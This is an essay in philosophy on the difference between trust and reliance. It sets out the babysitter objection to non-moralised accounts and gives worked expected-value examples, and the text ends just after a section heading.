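# The babysitter objection to non-moralised accounts of trust, and trust placed out of necessity

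## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The babysitter objection is an argument against theories that define trust without any moral condition. Roughly, the objection is that these theories make a babysitter count as trusted, and perhaps even trustworthy, merely because the parents had nobody else to leave the child with. Whether it works depends on how trust differs from merely relying on someone and on what it takes to deserve trust, and philosophers disagree about both.

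The modern debate dates from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier found that earlier moral philosophers had remarked on contracts, faith in God and trust in governments, but had given no general account of whom one should trust, in what way, and why. She proposed one, and many later theories began as corrections of it.

### Reliance

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do a certain thing, as a climber relies on a rope or a commuter on a car. In a 1994 article that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes, Richard Holton wrote that someone who relies on an event plans on it and works around the supposition that it will happen. She may do so even if she doubts that it will.

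De Fine Licht and Brülde (2021) argue in *On Defining “Reliance” and “Trust”* that a person relies on something for a result when she judges that it makes the result more probable. If the thing is an agent, she must also have beliefs about its competence, motivation and opportunity to act. They acknowledge that desperate cases are difficult for this account. Their example is a prisoner in a Nazi camp who relies on a guard to smuggle him out, although the guard dislikes him, because there is nobody else and the alternative is too horrible to imagine. They suggest that the prisoner deliberately focuses on the chain of events that ends in his freedom, and that if he cannot keep this up, he begins to doubt his judgement of reliance.

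The probability condition is easy to meet here, since even an unfriendly guard makes escape more likely than no guard at all. It is harder for the prisoner to believe that the guard is motivated to help, but Holton's definition does not require that belief. If the prisoner waits at the fence at the agreed hour, he is relying on the guard, whatever he thinks of the odds. Holton's definition therefore suits necessity cases better, where someone relies on another only because every alternative is missing or worse, because people in that position can rely on someone without first becoming hopeful.

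### Trust and trustworthiness

People usually trust someone to do particular things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of someone who trusts a neighbour to water her plants but not to look after her daughter. Philosophers therefore tend to treat trust as a three-place relation, in which A (the trustor) trusts B (the trustee) to do X. In Baier's version, the third element is a valued thing, so A trusts B *with* something and B has some discretion in looking after it. That discretion has limits. In Baier's view, a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it.

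Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton question whether the three-place relation is the basic one. They point out that hardly anyone analyses Antony's love for Cleopatra as a three-place relation, in which he loves her for her wit or some other feature, and they suggest that trust may be like love in this respect. The question can stay open here, because a necessity case concerns a particular person and a particular task, which the three-place form describes well enough.

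Trust is an attitude of the trustor, while trustworthiness is the property of the trustee that makes trust in her well placed. Either can be present without the other. A widow may trust an adviser with her savings even though he is untrustworthy and is secretly stealing them. Conversely, de Fine Licht and Brülde observe that people may trust foreign doctors less than domestic ones even while judging them just as trustworthy.

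On a common thin definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, someone is trustworthy for me if and only if I can trust her. "Can" here has to mean something like "can safely" or "can rightly", since otherwise the thieving adviser would become trustworthy as soon as the widow managed to trust him. In a thicker sense, trustworthiness is a virtue. Nancy Potter calls this "full trustworthiness" and reserves the term for people disposed to be trustworthy towards everyone, whereas specific trustworthiness belongs to a particular relationship. A parent who calls a sitter trustworthy could mean either, though full trustworthiness is far higher praise.

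The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes justified trust from well-grounded trust. Trust is justified when it is rational for the trustor, for instance because she has good evidence, and well-grounded when the trustee is trustworthy. If the adviser had forged his references skilfully, the widow's trust might be justified, but it could not be well-grounded.

### Why most philosophers want more than reliance

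Nearly everyone who writes on trust takes it to involve reliance. Most think it also involves something else, and they usually point to a difference in how people react when things go wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from a 2014 article by Katherine Hawley, in which a shelf gives way under a vase. The owner relied on the shelf and may well be disappointed in it, but feeling betrayed would be out of place. *Trusting What Ought to Happen* quotes a passage from the same article in which Hawley speaks of trusting a person to look after a vase. If a friend promised to keep the vase safe and then broke it while showing off at a party, the owner could reasonably feel betrayed as well as disappointed.

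The vase breaks in both cases, so the size of the loss cannot explain why betrayal is a fitting reaction to the friend but not to the shelf. Hawley and many others attribute the difference to the owner's prior attitude, and conclude that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor". But the reaction also depends on how the friend failed. If she tripped on the stairs, feeling betrayed would be no more fitting than it is with the shelf.

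One can merely rely on people as well as on things, so the example does not draw a line between the two. In a story that Baier uses, Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Her other example, which is closer to the babysitter case, illustrates her claim that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." After someone has poisoned food at the local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they may count on fear of the new security guards to deter the poisoner.

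One way to distinguish these cases is to separate two senses of "expect". A predictive expectation is a belief that someone *will* do something, such as the one Kant's neighbours had about his walk. A normative expectation is the view that someone *ought* to do it. The owner of the vase predicted that the shelf would hold and, presumably, that her friend would be careful, but she had a normative expectation only of her friend. Margaret Urban Walker and others put normative expectations at the centre of trust and explain betrayal as the response to someone's failure to meet one.

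The vase example is good evidence that there are two attitudes here, but it is less clear that the word "trust" belongs only to the richer one. Paul Faulkner applies it to both. What he calls predictive trust is reliance plus a belief that the trustee will come through, and when it fails the trustor is merely disappointed. Affective trust adds a normative expectation and leaves the trustor open to betrayal. Jonathan Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, goes further and argues that people really do trust inanimate objects, such as a ladder to hold their weight, which he takes to be a challenge to the orthodox view. Betrayal also seems the wrong word in some cases of apparent trust between people. Parents sometimes lend the car to a teenager whom they half expect to abuse the favour, hoping that the gesture will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic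 trust, and if the car comes back dented, the parents are more likely to feel disappointed than betrayed. Someone who wants a thin theory of trust can therefore accept everything Hawley says about how the owner should feel, and still deny that this feeling distinguishes trust from mere reliance.

### Goodwill, optimism and the readiness to feel betrayed

If trust is reliance plus some extra factor, the vase example doesn't settle what that factor is, because the friend differs from the shelf in many ways. She presumably wishes the owner well, she can respond to the thought that the owner is counting on her, and the owner can hold her responsible.

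Baier holds that to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill towards you, which differs from relying on their habits, their fear, or any other motive compatible with ill will. Minimal goodwill is enough, and the trustee may have other motives too. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits and also trust him to want his customers unharmed. Because goodwill has limits, trusting makes the trustor vulnerable, so Baier defines trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of goodwill. The trustee need not have invited the trust, or even know about it.

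Holton argues that relying on someone's goodwill is not enough for trust. A confidence trickster relies heavily on his victim's good nature, yet it would be odd to say that he trusts her. Other critics deny that trust requires goodwill. De Fine Licht and Brülde give the example of a passenger who trusts a taxi driver to take him to the right address even though he thinks she does not like him.

In "Trust as an Affective Attitude" (1996), Karen Jones kept the goodwill condition but changed the trustor's attitude to it. She described trust as optimism about the trustee's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that the trustee will be favourably moved by the thought that the trustor is counting on her. The expectation accounts for why people sometimes resent being trusted, since they may resent being counted on but could hardly resent being thought well of. For Jones, the optimism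 is a feeling, so a person can trust a neighbour to return the garden tools without believing that she will. According to *Demoralising Trust*, this optimism rests on attributing to the trustee a character trait such as benevolence, honesty or decency. The trustor need not always assume much; to feel safe in a public place, one need only suppose that the strangers there are without malice. Jones also held that only things with wills can be trusted, though she used "will" broadly enough to include firms, government bodies and artificial agents.

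She later gave up the theory. If goodwill means friendly feeling, too many cases of trust lack it. If it also covers motives such as conscientiousness, it becomes "a meaningless catchall" for any positive motive, a phrase from her later work quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Holton's own proposal, made in 1994, distinguishes trust by the stance from which the trustor relies, and it requires no particular motive. He called this the participant stance, building on P. F. Strawson's work on how people hold one another responsible. Taking it means treating the trustee as a person who answers for what she does, and in the case of trust it includes being ready to feel betrayed if she fails. Nobody takes that stance towards a shelf, and the trickster could not legitimately feel betrayed when his victim keeps her money.

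Hawley replies with an example in which her partner comes to rely on her to cook dinner every night. He treats her as a person, but he knows that she would hate this to become a matter of trust, and he would not be justified in feeling betrayed if one evening there were no dinner. So one can take the participant stance towards someone, rely on her, and still not trust her. A related complaint is that a readiness to feel betrayed does not determine when that feeling would be justified. Walker's normative expectations partly answer this complaint, since the trustor now holds that the trustee ought to have acted otherwise, but Hawley also wants some fact about the trustee that makes the expectation appropriate.

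### What makes an account moralised

On a moralised account, trust requires a moral attitude to the trustee, such as counting on her goodwill or holding her to a moral obligation. De Fine Licht and Brülde call their own view moralised because it requires the trustor to think that the trustee sees herself as morally obliged to do what she is trusted to do, or as responsible for caring about it.

The condition concerns how the trustor regards the trustee, so the task itself need not be morally acceptable. *Demoralising Trust* notes that someone can trust an accomplice to conceal a wrong, and depend on the accomplice's fidelity to do it, while thinking the concealment immoral. Some normative expectations are also not moral ones. For example, people hold one another to the rules of a game or the customs of an office, and a theory of trust that requires only that kind of "ought" is not a moralised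 theory on that account.

Baier's and Holton's accounts are therefore hard to classify. *Demoralising Trust* uses a narrower class, "moral-motivation theories", on which the trustor is willing to rely on the trustee because she is optimistic that moral motives will lead the trustee to act. Jones's 1996 theory belongs to this class, but Baier's does not, because she treats goodwill that rests on moral qualities as only one of the motives a trustor may count on. Holton does not explicitly treat betrayal as a moral emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* also express doubt that goodwill is necessarily a moral motive. On the wider definition, Baier's account counts as moralised because reliance on goodwill is one of the attitudes that definition lists. Holton's also counts if holding someone responsible in the way that makes feeling betrayed fitting is a moral matter.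 That seems the more natural reading of betrayal by a friend, though Holton's account does not require it.

Non-moralised accounts of trust set no moral condition on trust, but they can set other conditions. For Hawley, the trustor must believe that the trustee has a commitment to do the thing, whatever her motive for honouring it. For Russell Hardin, the trustor must expect that the trustee has made the trustor's interests part of her own. Both conditions go beyond reliance without requiring a moral attitude. Only the simple reliance account, the least demanding of the non-moralised accounts, stays close to reliance itself. It holds that to trust someone is to rely on her because that is the best option one has.

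## Accounts of trust without a moral condition

### The simple reliance account

On the simple reliance account, A trusts B to do X if and only if A relies on B to do X, and does so because this is A's best option. Reliance, in Holton's sense, only requires A to act on the supposition that B will do X. A needs no view of B's motives and need not even think that B will probably do X.

A traveller has an early flight, and her neighbour has promised to drive her to the airport. He often oversleeps, and she thinks there is a one in two chance that he will turn up, so she plans to take the night train instead. Then the railway cancels the train, she can't find a taxi, and she ends up waiting for the neighbour. On the simple reliance account, she did not trust him before the cancellation and she trusts him now, although neither he nor her opinion of him has changed. The babysitter objection depends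 on verdicts like this one, so it matters which other accounts also imply them.

Such a thin account is attractive because it covers a wide range of cases, including thieves who count on one another, parents who hand over the car keys without expecting much, and Tallant's ladder. It also separates what trust is from when a disappointed trustor has grounds for complaint, and only the grounds for complaint seem to depend on morality.

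No well-known defender of a non-moralised account holds the simple reliance account. Hardin and Hawley require more for trust, and so do the sociologists Diego Gambetta and James Coleman, whose views come closest to it. *Demoralising Trust* places Gambetta among the "risk-assessment" theorists, a label it takes from Jones. For these theorists, to trust someone is to stake something important on what that person does, because success is likely, the payoff is worth the risk, or the two together make a good enough bet. The appeal to payoff brings their theories close to simple reliance, since a large enough payoff can justify relying on someone who will probably fail. But the truster must still estimate the odds, which the simple reliance account does not require.

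### Probability and stakes

In "Can We Trust Trust?" (1988), Gambetta defined trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability with which an agent assesses that" another agent will perform a certain action (as quoted in *Theoretical Foundations of Trust*). A subjective probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how confident someone is. The definition also requires that the agent make her assessment before she can monitor the action, or regardless of whether she ever could, and that the action affect what she does herself. According to MeatballWiki, many papers in systems analysis repeat the definition as though it settled the matter.

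Gambetta treats trust as an estimate of probability. Unlike reliance, it requires the trustor to have a view of the odds but does not require her to act on it. Since probability comes in degrees, whether she trusts someone outright depends on a threshold, which is met when the probability is high enough for her to consider cooperating with him.

Moral character can affect the estimate on this view, but so can anything else that makes behaviour predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the position as requiring that the trustee have some motive to act and that the motive will last. This is a sensible simplification for explaining when people cooperate. For a firm deciding whether to share a warehouse, an honest partner and one that fears a lawsuit may merit the same estimate. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, describes the economists'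 version as purely calculative and points out that it assumes agents can assign a subjective probability to any future event.

The cancelled train can change whether the traveller trusts her neighbour only if "trust" means passing the threshold rather than the level of confidence itself. *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter on modelling trust in computer systems, distinguishes how much trust a person has in a situation from how much she needs in it. The traveller's confidence in her neighbour stayed at 0.5, but the cancellation lowered the confidence she needed before it made sense to wait for him, so she may now pass the threshold.

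Coleman's *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) supplies a formula for the threshold. Let p be the probability that the trustee will do as hoped, G the trustor's gain if he does, and L her loss if he does not. A rational trustor places trust when

p·G > (1 − p)·L,

that is, when her expected gain exceeds her expected loss. Solving for p turns this into a threshold:

p > L / (G + L).

The trustor's options affect G and L because she measures gains and losses against what she would have if she placed no trust. If K is the value to her of the trustee coming through, F the value of his failing, and N the value of her next best alternative, then G = K − N and L = N − F, and the threshold becomes (N − F) / (K − F). N appears only in the numerator, so a worse alternative always lowers the threshold.

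Suppose the traveller values arriving by car at 10, missing the flight at 0 and taking the night train at 8. While the train is running, G is 2 and L is 8, so she needs a probability above 0.8 before she should count on the neighbour. Once the train has gone, her next best alternative is to try hitchhiking, which she values at 1. G is now 9 and L is 1, so she needs a probability above only 0.1. Her estimate of 0.5 is too low while the train is running but high enough once it has gone. If her alternative were as bad as missing the flight, L would be zero and she should place trust at any probability above zero.

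Coleman compares the decision to a bet, in which only the stakes and the odds count. He leaves morality out because the trustee's conscience matters only as far as it affects p, the probability that the trustee proves trustworthy. As advice on what to do, the rule is hard to fault, since the traveller plainly should wait on the kerb. It is more contentious as a definition, on which trusting someone is nothing more than placing trust in them, because a person can place trust in Coleman's sense while privately expecting the worst.

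### Encapsulated interest

On Hardin's account, the trustor expects the trustee to do X because he has an interest in keeping up their relationship, which leads him to include her interests among his own. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest. For example, a garage owner who hopes for a customer's business for the next ten years has a reason to repair her brakes properly. She trusts him if she counts on him for that reason, but relies on him without trusting him if she counts on him only because an inspector is visiting the garage that day.

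*Demoralising Trust* reports that Hardin leaves out moral motives because philosophers who look for them have concentrated on close personal relationships and neglected the everyday dealings in which nobody judges anybody's character. His theory handles these dealings well, where people may know little about one another beyond where their interests lie.

Hardin's account does less well when the trustee's interest in the relationship is objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. The women have an interest in his not regarding them this way, but because they don't know that he does, he can disregard that interest and still look after their other interests. He seems to be trustworthy on Hardin's account, but the women would surely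 disagree if they knew his motive. Hardin could answer that trust concerns particular tasks, and that the women can trust this man to pay them on time. That is true, but it makes his trustworthiness look much like a good record of paying wages.

A person who trusts a friend to give him the benefit of the doubt does not expect the friend to do so because the friendship serves the friend's interests. *Demoralising Trust* also objects that Hardin's account wrongly attributes this thought to the person who trusts.

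On Hardin's account, a loss of options can affect trust only by changing the trustee's motives, and the effect may well be the opposite of the one under Coleman's rule. If the garage is the only one left in the valley, the owner no longer has to fear that the customer will go elsewhere, so he has less interest in treating her well. If she sees this, she has less reason to trust him, even though she has more reason to bring him her car. The cancelled train probably makes no difference to the traveller's trust in her neighbour, because the neighbour's wish to stay on good terms with her does not depend on whether the train runs.

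### Commitment

Hawley defines trust in terms of commitment rather than motive. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet that commitment. To distrust her is to believe that she has the commitment but not rely on her to meet it. Neither attitude is appropriate where there is no commitment, which explains why Hawley's partner should not feel betrayed when she cooks no dinner. The commitment may be "implicit or explicit, weighty or trivial", may come with a job or a role, and may be unwelcome. It also need not be to the trustor. If a daughter's friend has promised her a lift home from a party, and a parent therefore drinks several glasses of wine, the parent trusts the friend to keep a promise made to the daughter.

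Hawley uses a case, quoted in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, to separate commitment from moral obligation. Two armed strangers meet in a Wild West desert where everyone knows there are no rules. Each is morally obliged not to murder the other, but neither has undertaken, even tacitly, to let the other live. If one shoots, he shows many vices, but Hawley denies that untrustworthiness is one of them. On this view, a moral obligation is not enough to make trust appropriate. The person must be committed by something she has done or a role she occupies.

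Because reliance is one half of Hawley's definition, her verdicts can change with the trustor's options. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* gives the example of Ethel, who is going on holiday and needs someone to water her plants. Her friend Alice promises to do it. Her friend Alistair later offers too, and Ethel chooses him because he has had personal problems and a regular errand would get him out of the house. Ethel recognises Alice's promise but does not rely on it, so by Hawley's definition she distrusts Alice. That can't be right, since she thinks Alice perfectly dependable. Hawley might reply that Ethel releases Alice from her promise by declining the offer, so Alice no longer has the commitment that distrust requires. But this reply would not cover a case in which Ethel lets both promises stand and relies only on Alistair's.

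The paper proposes amending the definition so that a person distrusts someone only if she declines to rely on them *because* she doubts whether she can. She trusts someone whose commitment she recognises if she either relies on that commitment or, where she does not call on it, believes that she could rely on it. On this definition, Ethel trusts both friends.

The repair does not help with the traveller. While the train was running, she knew of her neighbour's promise but chose not to rely on it because she doubted him, so under both versions she distrusted him. After the cancellation she relies on him to keep the promise, so under both versions she trusts him, even though her opinion of him has not improved. This happens because reliance in Holton's sense does not require confidence, and neither does the rest of the definition. Anyone who finds this result unacceptable has to strengthen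 the notion of reliance or put a condition on what the trustor expects.

### The case against moral motives

Matthew Bennett does put such a condition on trust in *Demoralising Trust*, but first he argues that it should not be a moral one. He criticises moral-motivation theories, including Jones's 1996 account and those of Carolyn McLeod and Philip Nickel. For McLeod, the trustor expects moral integrity from someone whose values are close enough to her own. For Nickel, the trustor believes that the trustee has a moral obligation to do X and that this obligation will motivate him.

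One argument is that people often trust without judging anyone's moral character. Bennett takes two examples from Amy Mullin. A chess player trusts her regular opponent to be a good sport and not to play lazily. Someone trusts an adversary to be pleasant to him in front of mutual acquaintances, out of respect for the norms of civility. Neither needs to think the other person is benevolent or has moral integrity. Bennett admits that an obligation theory handles these cases better than a theory of character does, because sportsmanship and civility impose requirements. But those requirements need not be moral, and to that extent the examples also count against Nickel.

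The other argument is that people who trust someone can expect more of him than morality demands. If someone trusts a colleague to do a good job of organising a conference with her, she may expect thoughtful introductions for the speakers and a real interest in their papers. She might stop trusting him if he never did more than his duty. A defender of obligations can answer that she also expects him to do his duty, and Bennett largely grants this. The example is then compatible with a moralised account, on which a moral attitude is *necessary* for trust but trust can also involve more than that attitude.

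Bennett's longest example is meant to close this gap. Andrea and Ben have been close friends since childhood. Andrea spends a year abroad, and when she returns, Ben's tastes and interests have changed. He no longer finds her jokes funny, he turns down more and more of her invitations, and the friendship eventually ends. Andrea had trusted him to make time for her and to care about her life, and he has disappointed that trust. Yet he has done nothing wrong. Pretending to be her friend out of duty would have been dishonest and patronising. Bennett also allows us to add that he tried hard to save the friendship and told her so kindly.

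One can object that Ben has broken the obligations of a friend. Bennett replies that Ben owed Andrea time and care while he was her friend, but never owed it to her to remain one. One can also object that Andrea should have noticed the change and stopped trusting him. Perhaps she should have, but her earlier trust had no time limit, and it had already gone unfulfilled by the time she could have noticed.

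These replies are good, but they assume Andrea trusted that the friendship would last. Someone who connects trust with a readiness to feel betrayed could say that she trusted Ben with her secrets but merely took the friendship's future for granted. Bennett's description fits the way people talk about such losses, but it is less likely to persuade anyone who already thinks that disappointment without a wrong indicates mere reliance. The chess player and the civil adversary are therefore his better evidence, though he spends less time on them.

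### Confidence in another's commitment

Neither argument favours a less demanding theory, and Bennett's own account requires more than Hawley's. He holds that when we trust a person to do X, we depend on her to do it and are confident that a commitment we ascribe to her will motivate her to do it. Hawley does not require that the commitment be what motivates her. Bennett thinks Hawley should, and gives the example of Charlie, who promises to have dinner with him on Thursday, forgets, and accepts a mutual friend's invitation to what happens to be the same dinner. Bennett can be sure that Charlie will turn up as promised, but he would not take her arrival as evidence that she is trustworthy.

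In this account, a commitment can be normative or psychological. A normative commitment, such as a promise, binds a person whatever she wants. A psychological commitment is an attachment to something, such as a friendship or a project, that she knows gives her reasons of her own to act. On the restrictive version of the account, trusting someone always means ascribing a psychological commitment to her, while the non-restrictive version allows either kind. Bennett leaves the choice open, but he notes that people often ask for promises and contracts precisely when they do not trust one another.

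He adds further conditions to exclude exploitation and mere prediction. The trustor must see the trustee as responding to reasons, so someone who expects great things of a colleague because he is a workaholic is relying on his addiction rather than trusting him. The trustor must also share the commitment she ascribes to the trustee, which a confidence trickster does not, and must think that what she trusts the trustee to do serves that commitment. In Bennett's example, a parent trusts a babysitter to act for the good of the child.

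Requiring confidence rules out the move from distrust to trust that Hawley's definition allowed. The traveller on the kerb depends on her neighbour, but at even odds she is hardly confident that he will get up because he promised to, and the cancelled train gives her no new reason for confidence. Bennett describes someone in the lawless desert who puts down his gun in the hope that the stranger will do the same. Bennett says this is a gamble, not trust, unless the person is confident that the stranger will respond.

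A person's options still affect whether she trusts, because the definition also requires dependence. If the traveller had been confident in her neighbour all along, she would not have depended on him while she planned to take the train, but she would have once the train was no longer an option. Losing an alternative can therefore produce trust, but only in someone who is also confident in the other person.

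### The unquestioning attitude

All the conditions considered so far concern what the trustor expects or believes about the trustee. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen instead argues that to trust X to do P is to have "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". The attitude has two layers, which he models on Holton's analysis of resolutions. The trustor is disposed to accept immediately that X will do P, and to deflect questions about that acceptance. She may have thought hard before she came to trust, and strong enough evidence can still make her reconsider, but minor doubts do not. Trust varies in strength with these dispositions.

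Nguyen offers this as one form of trust among others, not as a replacement for accounts that concern relations between agents. He leaves out moral conditions for two main reasons. First, people can also have this attitude toward things that have no morals, such as a climbing rope or the ground. Second, a toddler who eats whatever his father gives him trusts his father completely, without attributing benevolence or a commitment to him. Nguyen argues that people need the attitude because their attention is limited and they could not get through a day if they questioned everything they depend on.

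Nguyen also tries to explain feelings of betrayal without morality. A person who trusts something in this way has made it part of how she thinks and acts, and when it fails she feels alienated from it, much as she might from her own failing memory. On his account, this is why a collapsing shelf is only annoying, while a car whose steering suddenly fails can feel treacherous. Nguyen adds that he depends on Apple's manufacturing staff to live up to their commitments to make working laptops, and that if they failed he might be furious but would not feel betrayed. This example is awkward for Hawley because it involves relying on a commitment without feeling betrayed when it is broken. However, the shock of an earthquake and the hurt caused by a disloyal friend may not be the same feeling, and Nguyen calls alienation a type of betrayal "or at least close neighbor".

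On this account, the difference between reliance and trust is clearest when people have no choice. Nguyen quotes a manual that warns trail runners not to trust wooden bridges or the churned-up ground beside them. He points out that the runner sometimes has nowhere else to put her foot, so the advice is to rely on the ground while watching it suspiciously. Nguyen's own experience after a head-on collision is harder for the probability theorists to explain. He relied on other drivers as much as before, and would have judged the average driver just as responsive to other people's needs. But he couldn't stop worrying about them, which he describes as a loss of trust. If he is right, trust can disappear while the reliance and the estimate stay the same.

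The traveller who keeps glancing up at her neighbour's dark window therefore relies on him but does not trust him. The cancellation changed her plans, but she is still unsure about him. *Contextual Trust* (Kearns 2022) would make her options relevant at one point, by requiring that the trustor also take the trustee's action as a means to one of her own ends, but it keeps the unquestioning attitude as a separate condition.

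Forced reliance can turn into trust over time. Nguyen describes a training method in which nervous climbers drop onto the rope repeatedly until falling bores them, and someone with only one bus to work may similarly stop wondering whether it will come. A person who is resigned may also stop asking whether help will come, because she has no use for the answer. But she is not disposed to accept that it will come, which Nguyen's definition of trust requires in addition to not questioning.

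## The babysitter case and the argument from it

A father has to go out for the evening and leaves his child with the only babysitter available. On the simple reliance account, he trusts her because he is relying on her and has no better option. That seems far too easy a way to come to trust somebody, and an even stranger way for somebody to become trustworthy.

Strictly speaking, the father has an alternative, since he could stay at home. Cofta (2019), in *Trust, choice, and self-preservation*, argues that people who say they have no choice mean that they dislike every alternative. How much the father dislikes staying at home depends on what he would miss, such as a film or a shift he needs to work to keep his job. Necessity therefore comes in degrees, and the verdict on the case may depend on how strong the necessity is.

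Baier's example of a babysitter who paints the nursery purple is about how much a trusted person may decide for herself, as is the babysitter example in Shemmer (2024), *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*. In the case discussed here, the important fact is that the sitter got the job because nobody else was free, and it hardly matters what she decides.

### What the father knows about the sitter

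Suppose first that the father knows nothing about the babysitter. He found her number on a noticeboard, and she was free. People in his position often say "I just had to trust her". *Trust and Mistrust*, a post for the philosophy radio programme Philosophy Talk, considers the idea that trust is only our name for "helpless dependence on others", such as a newborn's dependence on its mother, before suggesting that trust also involves some sort of guarantee, like a promise. But the father's remark may mean only that he had to leave the child with her. It is natural to say that he trusts her if he then enjoys his evening without worrying, but not if he rings every half hour. The story so far leaves open which he does, so intuitions about it are not worth much.

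Now suppose he knows that she is careless. Last month she left a neighbour's toddler alone in the garden while she took a phone call. He leaves his child with her anyway, because he will lose his job if he misses another shift. Hardly anyone would say that he trusts her. An older entry on trust in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts assuming the worst about someone as distrust, and describes typical trust as optimism that the other person will do something for us. The father need not assume the worst about her motives, since she may be very fond of children, but he is not optimistic about what she will do.

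Finally, suppose she has looked after his child for two years and is very good at it. He would pick her even if ten other sitters were free, but tonight all ten are busy. He plainly trusts her, although he has no more alternatives than the father with the careless sitter. So a lack of alternatives can't explain why that father doesn't trust his sitter.

This means that the simple reliance account cannot be repaired just by adding that the trustor must have a choice. Cofta reports that Lewicki and Bunker made a similar claim in 1995, that one cannot properly speak of trust where there is no choice. They would have to say that the father stops trusting his regular sitter when the last of the other ten takes another job. They could avoid this by counting staying at home as a choice, but then the father with the careless sitter has a choice too.

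The cases of the good sitter and the careless one seem to differ in what the father believes about the sitter. A psychology chapter on the site of FORRT, a network for teaching open research methods, makes this belief explicit in a similar example. People who leave their children with other adults express trust to the extent that they believe those adults are able and willing to look after the children well, and will do so.

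### What Coleman's rule recommends

Coleman's rule, on which a person should place trust when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, shows how the father's alternatives affect his decision. Let good care be worth 100 to him and let failed care cost him 1,000. The units are arbitrary, since doubling every figure would change nothing that follows. He knows nothing about the sitter except that most sitters manage, so he puts her chance of giving good care at 0.85. Hiring her is then worth

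0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 1,000 = 85 − 150 = −65.

If he would only miss a film that he didn't much want to see, he loses nothing by staying at home, and he should stay. A sitter would be worth hiring only if the chance of good care were above 1,000/1,100, or about 0.909.

If he would miss a day's pay, staying at home might cost him 200. Hiring the sitter is still worth −65, which is now the smaller loss. The threshold falls to (1,000 − 200)/1,100, or about 0.727, and she is well above it, though neither she nor his opinion of her has changed.

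For the careless sitter, take a chance of 0.6, and for the good one 0.97.

| What the father knows | Chance of good care | Value of hiring her | When he should hire her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | −65 | If staying at home costs more than 65 |
| She is careless | 0.6 | −340 | If staying at home costs more than 340 |
| She is good | 0.97 | +67 | Even if staying at home costs nothing |

A day's pay is therefore not enough to make hiring the careless sitter sensible. The father needs a stronger reason, such as avoiding the loss of his job, which might cost him 500. The threshold is then about 0.455, and he should hire her.

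The critic can accept all of this as advice about whom to hire. She objects only to calling the result trust.

### The argument step by step

The argument below is a reconstruction and does not come from any particular author.

1. To trust someone to do something is to rely on her to do it because that is one's best option.
2. The father relies on the sitter to look after his child because that is his best option.
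3. So the father trusts the sitter.
4. It is rational to take one's best option, so the father's trust is rational.
5. If it is rational to trust someone to do something, she is trustworthy in that matter.
6. So the sitter is trustworthy when it comes to looking after the child.
7. But she is not trustworthy.
8. So the simple reliance account, which is step 1, is false.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that its assumptions cannot all be true. To reject step 1 in particular, the critic needs a reason to think the other assumptions are more secure, and not all of them are.

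On Holton's definition of reliance, step 2 simply describes the case. De Fine Licht and Brülde prefer a stricter definition, on which relying on an agent requires beliefs about the agent's motivation and competence, so one might doubt whether the father relies on the careless sitter. But the difficulty then takes another form, because he still leaves his child with her that evening, and a defender of the simple account would want to call that reliance.

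Step 4 depends on step 1. If trusting the sitter just is relying on her as one's best option, whatever makes the reliance rational also makes the trust rational. Without step 1, the father could have an excellent reason to hire her without having any reason to trust her. Even theorists who base trust on self-interest can accept this. Frost-Arnold (2008), in *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science*, describes and criticises a rational choice account on which trust is rational when the truster has good reason to believe that acting trustworthily is in the other person's interest. The father's day's pay is not such a reason, because it concerns his interests rather than the sitter's.

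Much of step 5's appeal comes from the thin definition of trustworthiness, on which a trustworthy person is someone I can trust. The step follows if "can" means "can rationally", but not if it means "can safely", since the father may have good reason to hire someone who isn't safe.

The possible replies differ in which step they reject. The critic rejects step 1, saying that the father relies on the sitter without trusting her, but someone who agrees may still defend a richer account that has no moral condition. One can instead reject step 5, on the grounds that being chosen doesn't make a sitter trustworthy, without giving up the simple account. One can also reject step 4, on the grounds that necessity cannot make trust rational, but nobody can consistently reject step 4 while keeping step 1.

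Step 7 is true in the version of the case with the careless sitter and false in the version with the good one. The father can't tell whether it is true of the stranger from the noticeboard, who may be excellent. So the argument in this form works only with the careless sitter, and only if staying at home would be bad enough to make hiring her sensible.

The critic can avoid this by comparing two fathers who are considering the same stranger for the same evening and who both put her chance of giving good care at 0.85. Without her, one would miss a film and the other would lose a day's pay. Steps 1 to 5 imply that she is trustworthy for the father who would lose his pay, but not that she is trustworthy for the father who would miss the film. That is absurd even if she turns out to be a wonderful sitter, because trustworthiness is a property of the trustee and she is the same person in both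 houses. This version is better than the numbered one because it assumes nothing about how good she is.

A defender might answer that trustworthiness can vary with the trustor. *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024) quotes a 2012 definition by Karen Jones, on which B is trustworthy with respect to A in some domain if and only if B is competent in that domain and would treat the fact that A is counting on her as a compelling reason to act as A hopes. A sitter could easily meet this condition for one family and not for another, but only if her competence or her response to being counted on differed between them. Her response might differ, since some people try harder when they know that nobody else could come. But then the father's need would improve the care she is likely to give, and he should raise his estimate. In the example the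 estimate stays at 0.85 for both fathers, so Jones's definition gives no reason to treat them differently.

### Trust and trustworthiness as separate complaints

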